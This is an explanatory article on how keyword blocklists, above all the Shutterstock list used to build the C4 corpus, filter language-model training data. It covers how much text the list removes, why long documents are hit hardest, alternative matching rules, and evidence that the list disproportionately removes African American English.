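# What keyword blocklists remove from language-model training data, and what it costs

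## What is a blocklist filter, and how did one come to shape the C4 corpus?

A blocklist is a list of words or phrases, and a blocklist filter is a program that deletes text containing any of them. Developers of language models use these filters when they prepare a pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which a model is first trained. The largest corpora contain many billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody can read that much text, so developers use programs to sort it.

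Most open pretraining corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that holds encyclopedia articles and news alongside pornography, abuse and a great deal of junk. A word list seems an easy way to remove the unwanted pages, since it needs no training and runs fast. The best-known corpus filtered this way is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google engineers built in 2019. They deleted every page containing any word on a list that a stock-image company had written for its search box.

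### From web page to training text

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* how they made C4 from Common Crawl. Common Crawl saves web pages and strips out the markup, which yields about 20 terabytes of text a month. Most of this text consists of menus, error messages, duplicated passages and gibberish rather than prose. The text from one web address counts as one document, and most filters keep or delete whole documents.

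The team took the text from April 2019 and applied a series of simple rules to it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, kept a copy of version 2.3.0 of the published code in its library. That version first discards pages of more than 190,000 characters and keeps one copy of each web address. It then checks every page line by line, keeping only lines that have at least three words and end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. Most menus and headings fail this test. It also removes lines about cookies and privacy policies, and lines that mention Javascript, which are mostly notices asking the visitor to switch it on.

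The program discards a whole page if it finds the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", a curly bracket (common in computer code and rare in prose), or a word from the blocklist. It also drops any page with fewer than five sentences left. It then removes lines that recur across pages, and finally a language detector discards any page that it gives less than a 0.99 probability of being in English. Language detection comes last because, as the programmers noted in a comment, cleaning can change which language predominates on a page.

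The result was about 750 gigabytes of text. Google released the code but not the corpus, and running the code costs thousands of dollars, so the Allen Institute for AI rebuilt C4 and put it online. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, count 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in the rebuilt corpus. They also host a second version, C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST, which went through every step except the word list and has 395 million documents. Anyone can compare the two versions to see what the list removed.

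### The any-match rule

Raffel and colleagues removed any page that contained any word on the list, regardless of how often the word occurred, what it meant in context or what the rest of the page was about. The same pipeline handled Javascript notices by removing only the line and keeping the page, so deleting whole pages was a choice rather than a technical requirement.

A listed entry matches only if it has a character other than a letter from a to z on each side. "Essex" therefore passes, even though it ends in "sex", which is on the list. This rule avoids a known problem with profanity filters. In 1996, AOL's filter kept people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. But a hyphen is not a letter, so "same-sex marriage" does match. Capitals appear to make no difference, since the program checks a lower-case copy of each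 line.

The code is also slightly more lenient than the sentence in the paper. It checks for listed words only in lines that have passed the earlier line rules, so a listed word in a menu, or in a headline without a full stop, doesn't cause the page to be removed. The code also misses a listed word at the start of a line, because the pattern requires a character before the word. These details apply to version 2.3.0. TensorFlow, the Google software project whose dataset catalogue includes C4, lists later versions up to 3.1.0, which may handle these cases differently.

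A rule of this kind is more likely to delete long documents than short ones. If each word on a page independently has the same small chance *p* of being on the list, the rule deletes a page of *n* words with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in ten thousand, that probability is about 5 percent for a page of 500 words and about 39 percent for a page of 5,000. Real words cluster by topic, so actual figures will differ, but a court judgment still has many more chances to trigger the filter than a product description does.

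A page might contain the sentence "The form asks for the patient's age and sex." The word "sex" stands between a space and a full stop, so it matches the pattern, and the filter removes the whole page from the corpus. The page is a false positive, a text that a filter removes although it is not the kind the filter was meant to catch.

Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of the deleted text that was unwanted. Recall is the share of all the unwanted text that the filter deleted. Suppose a collection holds 50 pornographic documents, and a filter meant to remove pornography deletes 100 documents, 40 of them pornographic. Its precision is 40 percent, since the other 60 deletions are false positives, and its recall is 80 percent, since it caught 40 of the 50. A longer blocklist tends to raise recall and lower precision. Both measures require someone to judge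 which texts were unwanted. The removal rate, which is the share of a given kind of text that a filter deletes, can be measured without that judgment by identifying texts of that kind, such as recipes or legal documents, and counting them before and after filtering.

Word lists miss offensive text as well as removing harmless text. Dodge and colleagues point out that people can write hateful or lewd text without any "bad" word, for instance through innuendo. The Washington Post also found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, although the word is on the list. Whole-word matching may account for some of these, because the entry "swastika" does not match the plural.

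### A list written for a search box

The list predates C4 by seven years. Shutterstock, which licenses stock images, wrote it to filter its search box's autocomplete suggestions and the output of its recommendation engine. The company put the list online for others to use and extend, with a short introduction, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). The engineers decided what to include by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They said the answer was subjective and varied with culture, language and geography, and they called their own choices a best guess. The list now covers 28 languages. Dodge and colleagues give the same account of its origin, citing a 2021 article by the journalist Tom Simonite.

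The English part has about 400 entries. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), a study of language models and meaning, puts the number at 403. The entries include sexual terms, such as "porn" and "sex", and slurs, including one that Black speakers have reclaimed and that, as Dodge and colleagues note, is less offensive when a Black speaker says it. The list is fairly restrained compared with others of its kind. The 2024 study adopted it partly because it seemed to have fewer neutral words than the alternatives, and combined it with a list of 958 words that Google reportedly banned. The combined list has 965 words, so all but seven of Shutterstock's entries are also on the other list.

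The criterion makes sense for a search box. A company may prefer not to suggest the word "sex" to someone who has typed two letters, and it loses little by leaving the word out, because the customer can still type the rest. In a training corpus, the same entry removes the whole page on which the word appears. The engineers at Shutterstock were choosing what to suggest, which has no bearing on whether a text containing the word is worth learning from.

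Shutterstock no longer maintains the list, according to the page for an unofficial successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*. The successor is far longer, with nearly 13,000 English entries, many of them spelling variants people invented to evade filters. Its compiler moved 51 doubtful words into a separate file, with labels such as "medical, anatomic, biological term" and "sexual orientation". The compiler also advises developers to use word lists as one criterion among several.

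### Why the C4 team used it

Raffel and colleagues removed offensive language because they considered it, like placeholder text and source code, "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider", which were translation, summarization, question answering and text classification. The stated purpose was therefore to build a useful corpus for standard benchmarks, and the passage does not mention protecting users from harmful output. This matters for judging the filter because an offensive page can still help a model learn English, and the paper does not argue that pages containing the listed words are unhelpful.

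One of the people who made C4 gave a fuller explanation in a July 2022 interview with the researcher Will Orr. Orr reports in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* that the team consisted of nine engineers whose main job was to build a model, and that none of them was "the dataset person". Google's lawyers had to approve whatever the team released. They ruled out Google's own crawl of the web, which left the engineers with Common Crawl and its pornography and hate speech. Google would not have let them publish an exclusion list of its own, and the engineers were reluctant to decide for everyone what good web content is. Using a public list spared them that decision and, as they saw it, kept their personal opinions out of the corpus.

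Orr's interviewee called the list "the best bad option" and the filtering "bone-headed", and described the loss of text by and about marginalized people as "somewhat expected but not intended". This is one engineer's recollection three years later, but it fits the paper, where the list takes up one line among the cleaning rules. It also shows the weak point in the team's reasoning. The list already contained the opinions of Shutterstock's engineers about image search, and the C4 team adopted them unchanged.

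### Where the corpus and the rule went

Google built C4 to train T5, a family of models with up to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). T5 became a component of Imagen, Google's image generator. Dodge and colleagues list the Switch Transformer, one of the largest English language models in 2021, as another model trained on C4. Orr reports that C4 made up 12.5 percent of the training text of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model.

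Other developers have copied the method using their own lists. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch model whose training data excluded every document containing a word from a Dutch blocklist. The list includes "zak", which can be an insult but usually means a bag or a pocket, and "pleuritis", a curse that is also the medical term for an inflammation around the lungs. Fietje's developer acknowledges that the list is strict and includes words with inoffensive meanings, but accepts this for the sake of wide coverage. Later versions are planned to add measures such as automatic classification.

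Word lists are one of several tools for the job. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the methods for keeping harmful text out of training data into eight groups. Three of them come up repeatedly in comparisons with blocklists:

- A toxicity classifier is a trained model that scores text for abusive, hateful or obscene content. The developer picks a score above which text goes.
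- A quality filter keeps text that resembles a chosen reference. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on samples from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended, and removed web documents that looked too different from these.
- A web-address list blocks whole sites or single pages by their address, whatever words they contain.

Corpus builders also often borrow lists of web addresses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which presents a new version of the multilingual OSCAR corpus, uses a list of about 3.7 million addresses, known as UT1, to handle adult content. People and automated programs add to that list several times a week, and its usual users are schools that want to control what pupils can open.

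## How much text does the C4 blocklist remove, and what kind?

The Allen Institute for AI describes C4 and C4 without the blocklist as "exactly the same" apart from the word filter, so the difference in size between them is the amount of text the list removes. The differences and averages below are calculated from the totals that Dodge and colleagues published for each version.

| | Documents | Tokens | Compressed size | Tokens per document |
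|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 380 GB | 501 |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | 305 GB | 427 |
| Difference | 30 million (8%) | 42 billion (21%) | 75 GB (20%) | 1,400 |

The blocklist removes about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens. The documents it removes therefore average about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average of 427 for those it keeps. Because models train on tokens, the document count alone understates the loss by more than half.

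Exact counts change the estimates only slightly. TensorFlow's catalogue page, *c4*, lists about 393.8 million documents without the blocklist and 365.2 million with it. On these counts, the blocklist removes 28.6 million documents, or 7.3 percent, and the removed documents average about 1,470 tokens.

The gap is also a net figure. The code that Hugging Face preserved applies the blocklist before it removes lines that recur across pages, and it keeps each recurring line on only one page. If that page contains a listed word, the blocklist deletes the page first, and the line stays on another page instead. C4 can therefore contain text that the version without the blocklist lacks. The number of pages the blocklist removes is probably somewhat higher than the gap, but the totals are not enough to calculate the difference.

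### Why long documents suffer most

As described earlier, the any-match rule deletes a document of *n* words with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so longer documents are more likely to be deleted. This effect is strong even when listed words are very rare. When *p* is 1 in 20,000, the rule deletes about 2 percent of 400-word documents and 22 percent of 5,000-word documents.

This effect alone can make the rule remove a larger share of tokens than of documents, even if listed words are equally common in every subject. In a set of 900 pages of 400 words and 100 pages of 5,000 words, with the same *p*, the rule deletes on average 18 of the short pages and 22 of the long ones, or 4 percent of the pages and 14 percent of the words.

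The published totals don't show whether length explains the whole gap in C4, because they don't include the spread of document lengths. Under this model, the average length of the deleted documents can't exceed the average for all documents multiplied by 1 + *c*², where *c* is the standard deviation of document length divided by the mean. For the average to rise from 501 tokens overall to 1,400 among deleted documents, *c* must be at least 1.3. This is plausible, since web pages vary widely in length. It is also plausible that some kinds of text that attract listed words, such as erotic fiction, tend to be long.

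The rate of 1 in 20,000 is an illustration, and it is too low for C4. At that rate, the rule would delete at most 2.5 percent of documents averaging 501 words, however their lengths varied. For the rule to delete 7 percent, at least one word in about 7,000 would have to be on the list.

The model's main fault is the assumption that words occur independently. Once a rare word has appeared in a document, it tends to appear there again more often than its overall frequency would predict, an effect linguists call "burstiness". *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) finds that the effect is generally stronger for rarer words, and most blocklist entries are rare. *Beyond word frequency* (2009) attributes it to meaning, because people use a word repeatedly while they are on its subject and then stop. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*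 (2020) gives the researcher Kenneth Church's rule of thumb that if a topical word has probability *p* of occurring once in a text, the probability of its occurring twice is about *p*/2, rather than the *p*² that independence would predict.

When listed words cluster in this way, the blocklist removes fewer documents for a given frequency of those words. At a frequency of 1 in 20,000, a thousand 400-word pages contain 20 listed words. If the words fall independently, they appear on almost 20 different pages, but if they come five to a page, they appear on only four. The formula therefore overstates the loss. It also overstates the effect of length across the web as a whole, because length matters most among documents on similar subjects. A 200-word advertisement for pornography will almost certainly be removed, while a 5,000-word history of bridges will probably stay.

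### What the deleted documents are about

Dodge and colleagues grouped a random sample of 100,000 deleted documents by vocabulary to find out which subjects the list removes text about. They converted each document into a set of word weights called TF-IDF, which are higher for words that are frequent in that document and rare in the others. After compressing these weights into fewer dimensions, they sorted the documents into 50 groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that starts by placing 50 centres among the documents. It assigns each document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups settle.

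Sixteen of the 50 clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31 percent of the documents. Other clusters covered science, medicine and health, law and politics, religion, gaming, and infant care. If the sample is representative, about 20 million of the deleted documents belong to clusters that are not largely sexual.

The remaining 69 percent is not a measure of the list's false positives. Some of those documents are hate speech, which the C4 team also wanted to remove, and Dodge and colleagues mention hate speech alongside pornography when they describe the clusters. More importantly, a cluster's label describes its typical vocabulary and may be wrong about any one document. A medical cluster could include an abusive rant about doctors, and a sexual cluster could include a sex-education leaflet, which shares much of its vocabulary with a pornographic story. K-means also puts every document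 into exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well. Like the blocklist, the method considers which words appear on a page but not how the sentences use them.

The number of clusters is a judgement too. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat websites whose creators describe themselves, also chose 50, because that number gave distinctive topics that people could interpret. With 20 clusters or 200, some groups would merge or split, and the 31 percent figure would probably change. Sampling error is trivial by comparison, at about 0.3 percentage points either way with 100,000 documents. The 31 percent is also a share of documents, so the sexual share of the 42 billion lost tokens may be higher or lower.

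Dodge and colleagues say that determining what a filter has removed is a fundamentally hard problem, and they expect that even human annotators would not fully agree. Their clusters do support the narrower claim that most of the deleted documents don't have a mainly sexual vocabulary. They don't report how many listed words each document contained. That count would show how many documents were removed because of a single word, and so how many a less strict rule would have kept.

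### How other matching rules would change the loss

The C4 team could have kept the list and changed what happens when a word matches. The table below applies the independence model to four rules, again with *p* at 1 in 20,000. The first three rows give the chance that the filter deletes the document, and the last gives the share of the text it removes.

| Rule | 400 words | 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|
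| Delete the document on any match | 2% | 22% |
| Delete the document on two or more matches | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| Delete the document if more than 1 word in 1,000 matches | 2% | under 0.0001% |
| Delete only the matching sentence, at 20 words a sentence | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A minimum count of two spares every document with exactly one match, which might cut deletions by about half. This estimate comes from Church's rule of thumb that about half of the texts that contain a topical word once contain it again. It is rough, because his rule concerns one word repeated and the list has 400. If matches were independent, the probability of deletion would fall to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), which the table shows as a hundredfold reduction for short documents. The real reduction is much smaller because words tend to repeat within a document. The documents spared are those that mention a listed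 word in passing.

*mOSCAR* (Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues, 2024), a multilingual corpus of web pages with their images, excludes a document only if it contains at least two distinct words from a list of toxic terms, because words such as "breast" have harmless uses. A page that repeats "breast" but contains no other listed word stays in. The filter removed between 0.47 and 2.13 percent of documents, depending on how much text a language had.

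The team then read random samples of 1,000 removed documents in English and French and found 568 with toxic content. They don't make clear whether they read 1,000 documents in total or 1,000 in each language, so the toxic share was either 57 or 28 percent. A large share of what the two-word rule removed was therefore harmless, although an earlier step had already deleted pages that matched a pattern for adult content, which took out many of the easiest cases.

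Some developers set the minimum much higher. *WebCode2M* (2024), a dataset of web page designs and their code, drops a page only if it contains more than 20 occurrences of listed words. The reasoning is that an ordinary page may include a few such words, while an adult site has far more. A fixed count still favours short documents, because a pornographic page of 100 words can easily stay under the limit while a long novel can exceed it.

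A density threshold corrects for length by dividing the number of matches by the number of words. This ratio approaches *p* in long documents, so if the threshold is well above *p*, longer documents are less likely to be removed. At the threshold in the table, one match removes a 400-word page, but removing a 5,000-word page takes six. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a filter of this type, which removed about 1 percent of the documents in each language. The project also asked native speakers to shorten the lists by keeping only words associated with pornography and always used in a sexual sense, and by taking out every word referring to race or sexual orientation. Those shorter lists must explain some of the difference from C4's 7 or 8 percent.

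If a filter deletes single sentences instead of whole documents, a long document loses the same share of its text as a short one. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this kind of filtering and found that Hatebase, a lexicon of hate speech, removed less than 1 percent of sentences. Hatebase has different entries from the Shutterstock list, so this figure doesn't show how much C4 would have lost. Sentence deletion also removes the most explicit sentences of a pornographic story but leaves the rest in the corpus, and it can remove a sentence from a harmless article that the next one depends on.

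Google later tried a softer version of the any-match rule. *UniMax* (2023) describes the training corpus for umT5, a multilingual relative of T5. The filter for that corpus let through a random 0.1 percent of documents with listed words, to give the model at least minimal exposure to every term. This should help with tasks such as detecting toxic text. On C4, the same rule would have kept only about 29,000 of the 28.6 million deleted documents. The original T5 had almost no exposure to the listed terms. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, drew its English vocabulary from the filtered corpus, so it has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex", as Dodge and colleagues point out.

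The umT5 team also dropped any term that filtered out more than 10 percent of a language's documents. A limit that high catches only gross errors. In C4, the entire English list removes less than 8 percent of documents, so no single term in it would have reached the limit.

The words on a blocklist can affect how much text it removes more than the number of matches it requires. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a list of terms such as "pathogen" to try to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. The filter required at least two matches, yet it flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, more than C4's any-match rule removed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar share, 9.30 percent, for a keyword filter meant to catch discussion of AI. That filter deliberately favoured recall over precision, and the paper describes the approach as unsuitable for production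 models.

*Deep Ignorance* also tested a way to use a broad blocklist without deleting every document it matches. The blocklist flagged 9.36 percent of documents in the text for the last stage of training. A trained classifier then checked the flagged documents and marked only 4.96 percent of all documents for removal, so nearly half of those flagged could stay.

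## Does it remove African American English and other dialects more often?

The blocklist removes 7 or 8 percent of documents overall, but the rate differs widely between varieties of English. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist and found that the list had removed 42 percent of the documents they classified as African American English and 6.2 percent of those they classified as White-aligned English. African American English is a variety with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many but not all African Americans and by some other people.

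Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to score each document for each of four kinds of English, then assigned the document to the kind with the highest score. They did not try to identify who wrote each document, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable.

| Assigned dialect | Removal rate | Share of C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
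| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These rates don't quite match the sizes of the two corpora. Nearly all documents are in the White-aligned category, so the overall rate should be about 6.3 percent, but the document totals give 7.3 to 7.6 percent. Dodge and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is small compared with the gap between 6 and 42 percent, and it matters much less than whether the labels are right.

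### How the model assigns a dialect

In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built the model to find African American English on Twitter without labelling tweets by hand. They began with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013 and kept those whose coordinates fell inside a US census area. To focus on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links and tweets from anyone with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million people.

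Blodgett and colleagues matched each tweet to its census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents, and recorded what percentage of the residents were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these percentages over all of a person's tweets. They treat the result as a rough guide to the author and the neighbourhood, not as the author's race.

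The model has one "topic" for each of the four census categories, which is a table giving the probability of each of about 192,000 words. It is trained on the assumption that people draw their words mostly from the topics that match their neighbourhood, although any single tweet can differ. Words that are unusually common in largely black neighbourhoods therefore become more probable in the African American topic. The spelling "sumn", for "something", is 521 times as probable there as in the rest of the model.

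To score a new text, the model divides each word *w* among the topics in proportion to

(*N*ₖ + *α*) × *φ*ₖ(*w*)

Here *φ*ₖ(*w*) is the probability of the word in topic *k*, *N*ₖ is the number of the text's other words currently assigned to that topic, and *α* is a small constant. The model repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. A topic's score is then roughly the share of the text's words that the topic accounts for, so a score of 0.6 for African American English does not mean there is a 60 percent chance that the author was writing in the dialect. The model also ignores word order, so shuffling a page's words would not change its score.

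On tweets, the scores track the dialect. Blodgett and colleagues searched for constructions linguists have long associated with African American English, such as the habitual "be" in "I be tripping". The habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in tweets by people whose language matched the African American topic as in tweets by people whose language matched the white one. The constructions became more common as the score rose to about 0.8, then less common above that. Blodgett and colleagues suggest this may be because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter.

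The Hispanic and Asian topics are less reliable. An early version of the model with two categories put Spanish words in the African American topic. The four-category version put them in the Asian topic, along with words from other foreign languages, rather than the Hispanic one. Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what either topic had learned and excluded text that scored high on them from their dialect corpora. Dodge and colleagues renamed the Asian topic "other" but kept the Hispanic one. The 32 percent removal rate for Hispanic-aligned English is therefore much weaker evidence than the figure for African American English, because it depends on a category that Blodgett and colleagues did not trust.

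### The same model on twelve corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the model to 12 open pretraining corpora. They found 447,032 documents with African American English as the most likely label in C4 without the blocklist, and 280,604 in C4 itself, which is 37 percent fewer. This is a little below the other study's 42 percent, although both studies used the same model on the same two corpora. Many documents lie close to the boundary between two labels, so small differences in preparing the text could explain the gap.

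| Corpus | Documents labelled African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino-mix | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| OLMo-mix (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

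Deas and colleagues included FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, as a baseline. The table shows that even without the blocklist, only about one document in 900 in C4 has the label. The share in RedPajama, most of which also comes from Common Crawl, is about a tenth of C4's. The blocklist makes this text rarer, but it is not the main reason the text is rare. Other filters contribute, and most of the 16 automated filters that Deas and colleagues tested also favoured White-aligned text.

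The blocklist also changes which features of the dialect remain. Deas and colleagues used a second classifier, CGEdit, to detect 17 grammatical constructions. All 17 were less frequent in C4 than in the version without the blocklist, and their order of frequency also changed. The zero copula, which leaves out a form of "be", as in "he running", was the most frequent construction without the list but far less prominent in C4. Multiple negation, as in "none of my cars ain't rented", was also among the most frequent without the list. Negative inversion ("don't nobody know") and plurals without an *-s* are common in speech but were rare in both versions.

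A word list can't detect a missing "is", so it must affect grammar indirectly. Perhaps people leave out the copula most in casual writing, where they also swear most. Deas and colleagues point out that such features vary with region and class, so filtering may affect some speakers more than others, such as those who are Southern or working-class. They couldn't test this because they had no information about the writers. They used CGEdit only for trends across many documents because it isn't reliable enough for single texts. Its developers also didn't build it for web pages.

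### What native speakers found

A model that learned from tweets of nine or ten words may well be inaccurate on web pages of several hundred. Deas and colleagues therefore asked three native speakers of African American English, all of whom had studied linguistics or computational linguistics, to judge a sample of 1,054 texts. Three quarters came from C4 and the rest from the version without the blocklist. One question was whether any part of the text showed features of the dialect, and the readers agreed well on this, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

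| Model's score | Documents in C4 | Share in which readers found dialect features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

Most of the labels were wrong, and the higher the score, the less often the readers found the dialect. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and the names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. This is probably because real conversation is full of words that all varieties of English share, which lower the score, whereas a page of rappers' names has few of them. On web text, keeping only texts that score above 0.8 selects some of the worst examples, though earlier studies often did this because they considered those texts the safest.

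The lowest band holds 70 percent of the documents in the table, but the readers checked only about 105 texts from it, so its figure could be off by 10 percentage points either way. They checked nothing that scored below 0.5. C4 has 280,604 documents with the label, and the five bands contain only about 60,000 of them, so nearly four in five scored below 0.5. A document gets the label when its score for the dialect is the highest of four, so a score just above 0.25 can be enough. These low-scoring pages could be standard English with some slang, or long pages that quote the dialect in places.

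Many of the texts that do contain the dialect are not everyday language. About 12 percent of the labelled documents in C4 share a run of eight tokens with a published hip-hop lyric. Deas and colleagues consider this an underestimate because the method misses lyrics with altered spellings, although eight tokens is short enough that some matches may be coincidence. Of the C4 texts in which the readers found dialect features, they thought 51 percent were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not look human-written. Others came from company social media accounts borrowing the style, or from forum users who exaggerated it. The readers may have been somewhat strict. In an earlier study by several of the same researchers, people judged 21 percent of texts written by African American English speakers to be unnatural or machine-made.

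### What is left of the 42 percent

Because of these errors, the 42 percent figure doesn't measure how much of all the African American English on the web the list removes. The model must have missed some pages in the dialect, as well as labelling some pages wrongly. C4 without the blocklist has roughly 380 million documents in the White-aligned category. If one in a thousand of them contained a substantial amount of African American English, the model would have missed 380,000 documents, nearly as many as it labelled African American English. Nobody knows how often the list removes such documents.

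The wrong labels do not fully account for the gap, however. If the model had labelled pages at random, the list would have removed the labelled pages at the ordinary rate of 7 or 8 percent. For the errors to produce the whole gap, the list would have to remove mislabelled pages far more often than correctly labelled ones. For example, if 40 percent of the labelled pages were correctly labelled and the list removed 7 percent of those, it would have to remove 65 percent of the rest to reach 42 percent overall.

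The readers, however, found African American English more often in the labelled texts that the list had deleted than in those it had kept. If this holds generally, the list removes genuine documents at a higher rate than mislabelled ones, and the 42 percent figure is too low for the genuine documents. For example, if half of the deleted documents and a third of the kept ones were genuine, the list would have removed 52 percent of the genuine documents. The evidence is limited, because only about 260 of the texts came from the version without the blocklist. A slur may also have made some texts easier to recognise as African American English.

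A more serious worry is that the model and the blocklist both rely on vocabulary. If a blocked word is more probable in the African American topic than in the others, each use of it raises a document's score for African American English. Some documents could then be in the category partly because they contain blocked words, which would make the measured removal rate for the category too high. Blodgett and colleagues found disguised swear words such as "axx" and "bxtch" among the words most strongly tied to the African American topic, so the undisguised forms may also raise the score. One word hardly changes the score of a 500-word page, but it could move a page that was close to the boundary into the category.

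Researchers could test this by deleting the listed words from every document before scoring it and then recalculating the removal rates. Neither Dodge and colleagues nor Deas and colleagues report doing so. The grammatical evidence helps a little, since a zero copula is unrelated to swearing and it fell from first place when the list was applied. But Deas and colleagues checked grammar only in documents the vocabulary model had already selected.

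The comparison also leaves out text removed by language detection, because even the version of C4 without the blocklist had been through that step. Blodgett and colleagues tested a popular language detector, langid.py, on tweets and found that it classed 13.2 percent of those in African American English as non-English, against 7.6 percent of those in White-aligned English. When they read 300 tweets that this detector and Twitter's own had rejected, only three were clearly not in English. C4 used a different detector, so these rates don't apply to it directly, but language detection probably removed some African American English before the blocklist ran.

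The list fairly clearly removes African American English more often, but how much more often is uncertain. Two teams found this gap, and it appeared both when the readers identified the dialect and when the grammar classifier did.

### Listed words or kinds of website?

The list could remove African American English more often for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is that some listed words are ordinary words in the dialect. The clearest example is the slur that Black speakers have reclaimed and can use as a friendly form of address among themselves. The any-match rule deletes pages where someone uses it this way as well as pages of racist abuse. If such words account for most of the loss, a developer could recover much of the text by taking a few entries off the list.

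The list also misses words disguised with asterisks or changed letters, and Deas and colleagues found such words in the text that survives in C4. The filter can therefore keep a page where the writer or the website has masked a reclaimed slur, but it removes the same page if the word is written out.

The other possible cause is the type of site where people write the dialect. African American English is mainly spoken, and little of it appears in the kinds of document that make up most of the web. Deas and colleagues looked up the addresses of the labelled documents in a directory of about 99,000 popular websites. Most of the documents they could match came from entertainment sites, with content such as hip-hop lyrics, and many others came from social media and forums. People of every background swear in lyrics and on forums. If the type of site is the main cause, removing a few words from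 the list would help less, and a rule that allows an occasional match would help more.

Nearly 15 percent of the labelled documents in C4 without the blocklist overlap with hip-hop lyrics, against 12 percent in C4. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the list removed about half of the lyric pages and about 35 percent of the rest. Excluding lyrics lowers the overall loss of 37 percent by only two points, though the true effect may be larger because the method misses some lyrics.

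Document length probably doesn't explain the difference in removal rates. The any-match rule deletes long documents more often, but documents in African American English seem to be shorter. In the samples that Deas and colleagues took from RedPajama-v2, they averaged 510 words or tokens, against 785 for White-aligned English. The independence model used earlier implies that, even at equal length, listed words would have to be 8.5 times as common in the African American English documents to produce removal rates of 42 and 6.2 percent. A difference that large could come from vocabulary, the type of website or both.

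Separating the two would require a comparison within one kind of site, such as between posts in African American English and White-aligned English on the same forums. Counting which blocklist entries triggered the deletions would be a simpler first step, but neither study reports such a count.

### Other varieties of English

There is very little evidence about Indian, Nigerian or Caribbean English. The C4 figures provide none, because the model behind them was trained on tweets sent in the United States and has no category for these varieties. It assigns text in an unfamiliar variety the nearest of its four labels. Deas and colleagues found that it had labelled a passage in Hawai'ian Creole as African American English. One of the lyrics they quote from C4, which begins "You go dey hear", appears to be in Nigerian Pidgin.

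Pages hosted in some countries with many English speakers are rare in C4. Dodge and colleagues checked where 175,000 of its pages were hosted. For every 1,000 pages hosted in the United States, they found 34 in India, one in the Philippines, and fewer than one each in Pakistan and Nigeria. But many websites use servers outside their own country, and the pages were counted after all the filters had run, so we can't tell from the count what the blocklist removed.

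Studies of other filters come closer to an answer. *AboutMe* reports that a set of quality rules from the language model Gopher removed 30 percent of English pages from websites in Southern Asia and 26 percent from those in Northern America. The gap is modest, and the rules check features such as length and repetition rather than offensive words. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the Dolma corpus's language filter recognised every document in a collection of English from nine countries. The filter used a lenient threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.99 for C4.

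A recent experiment suggests that results for one dialect don't carry over to another. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) studied filters that block unsafe requests to image generators. A language model rewrote harmless requests in several dialects, and a classifier called NSFW-T then checked them. It wrongly flagged 15.6 percent of the requests in standard American English, 32.4 percent in African American English and 43.8 percent in Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican Americans. The rate for Indian English was almost the same as for standard American English, and the rate for Jamaican English was only 8 percent. A trained classifier reacts to much more than a fixed set of words, so these results are weak evidence about the Shutterstock list.

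The same kind of test would be easy to run on a word list. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) examines a toxicity classifier using 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. Counting the listed words in each country's tweets would give a first estimate, at least for casual writing.

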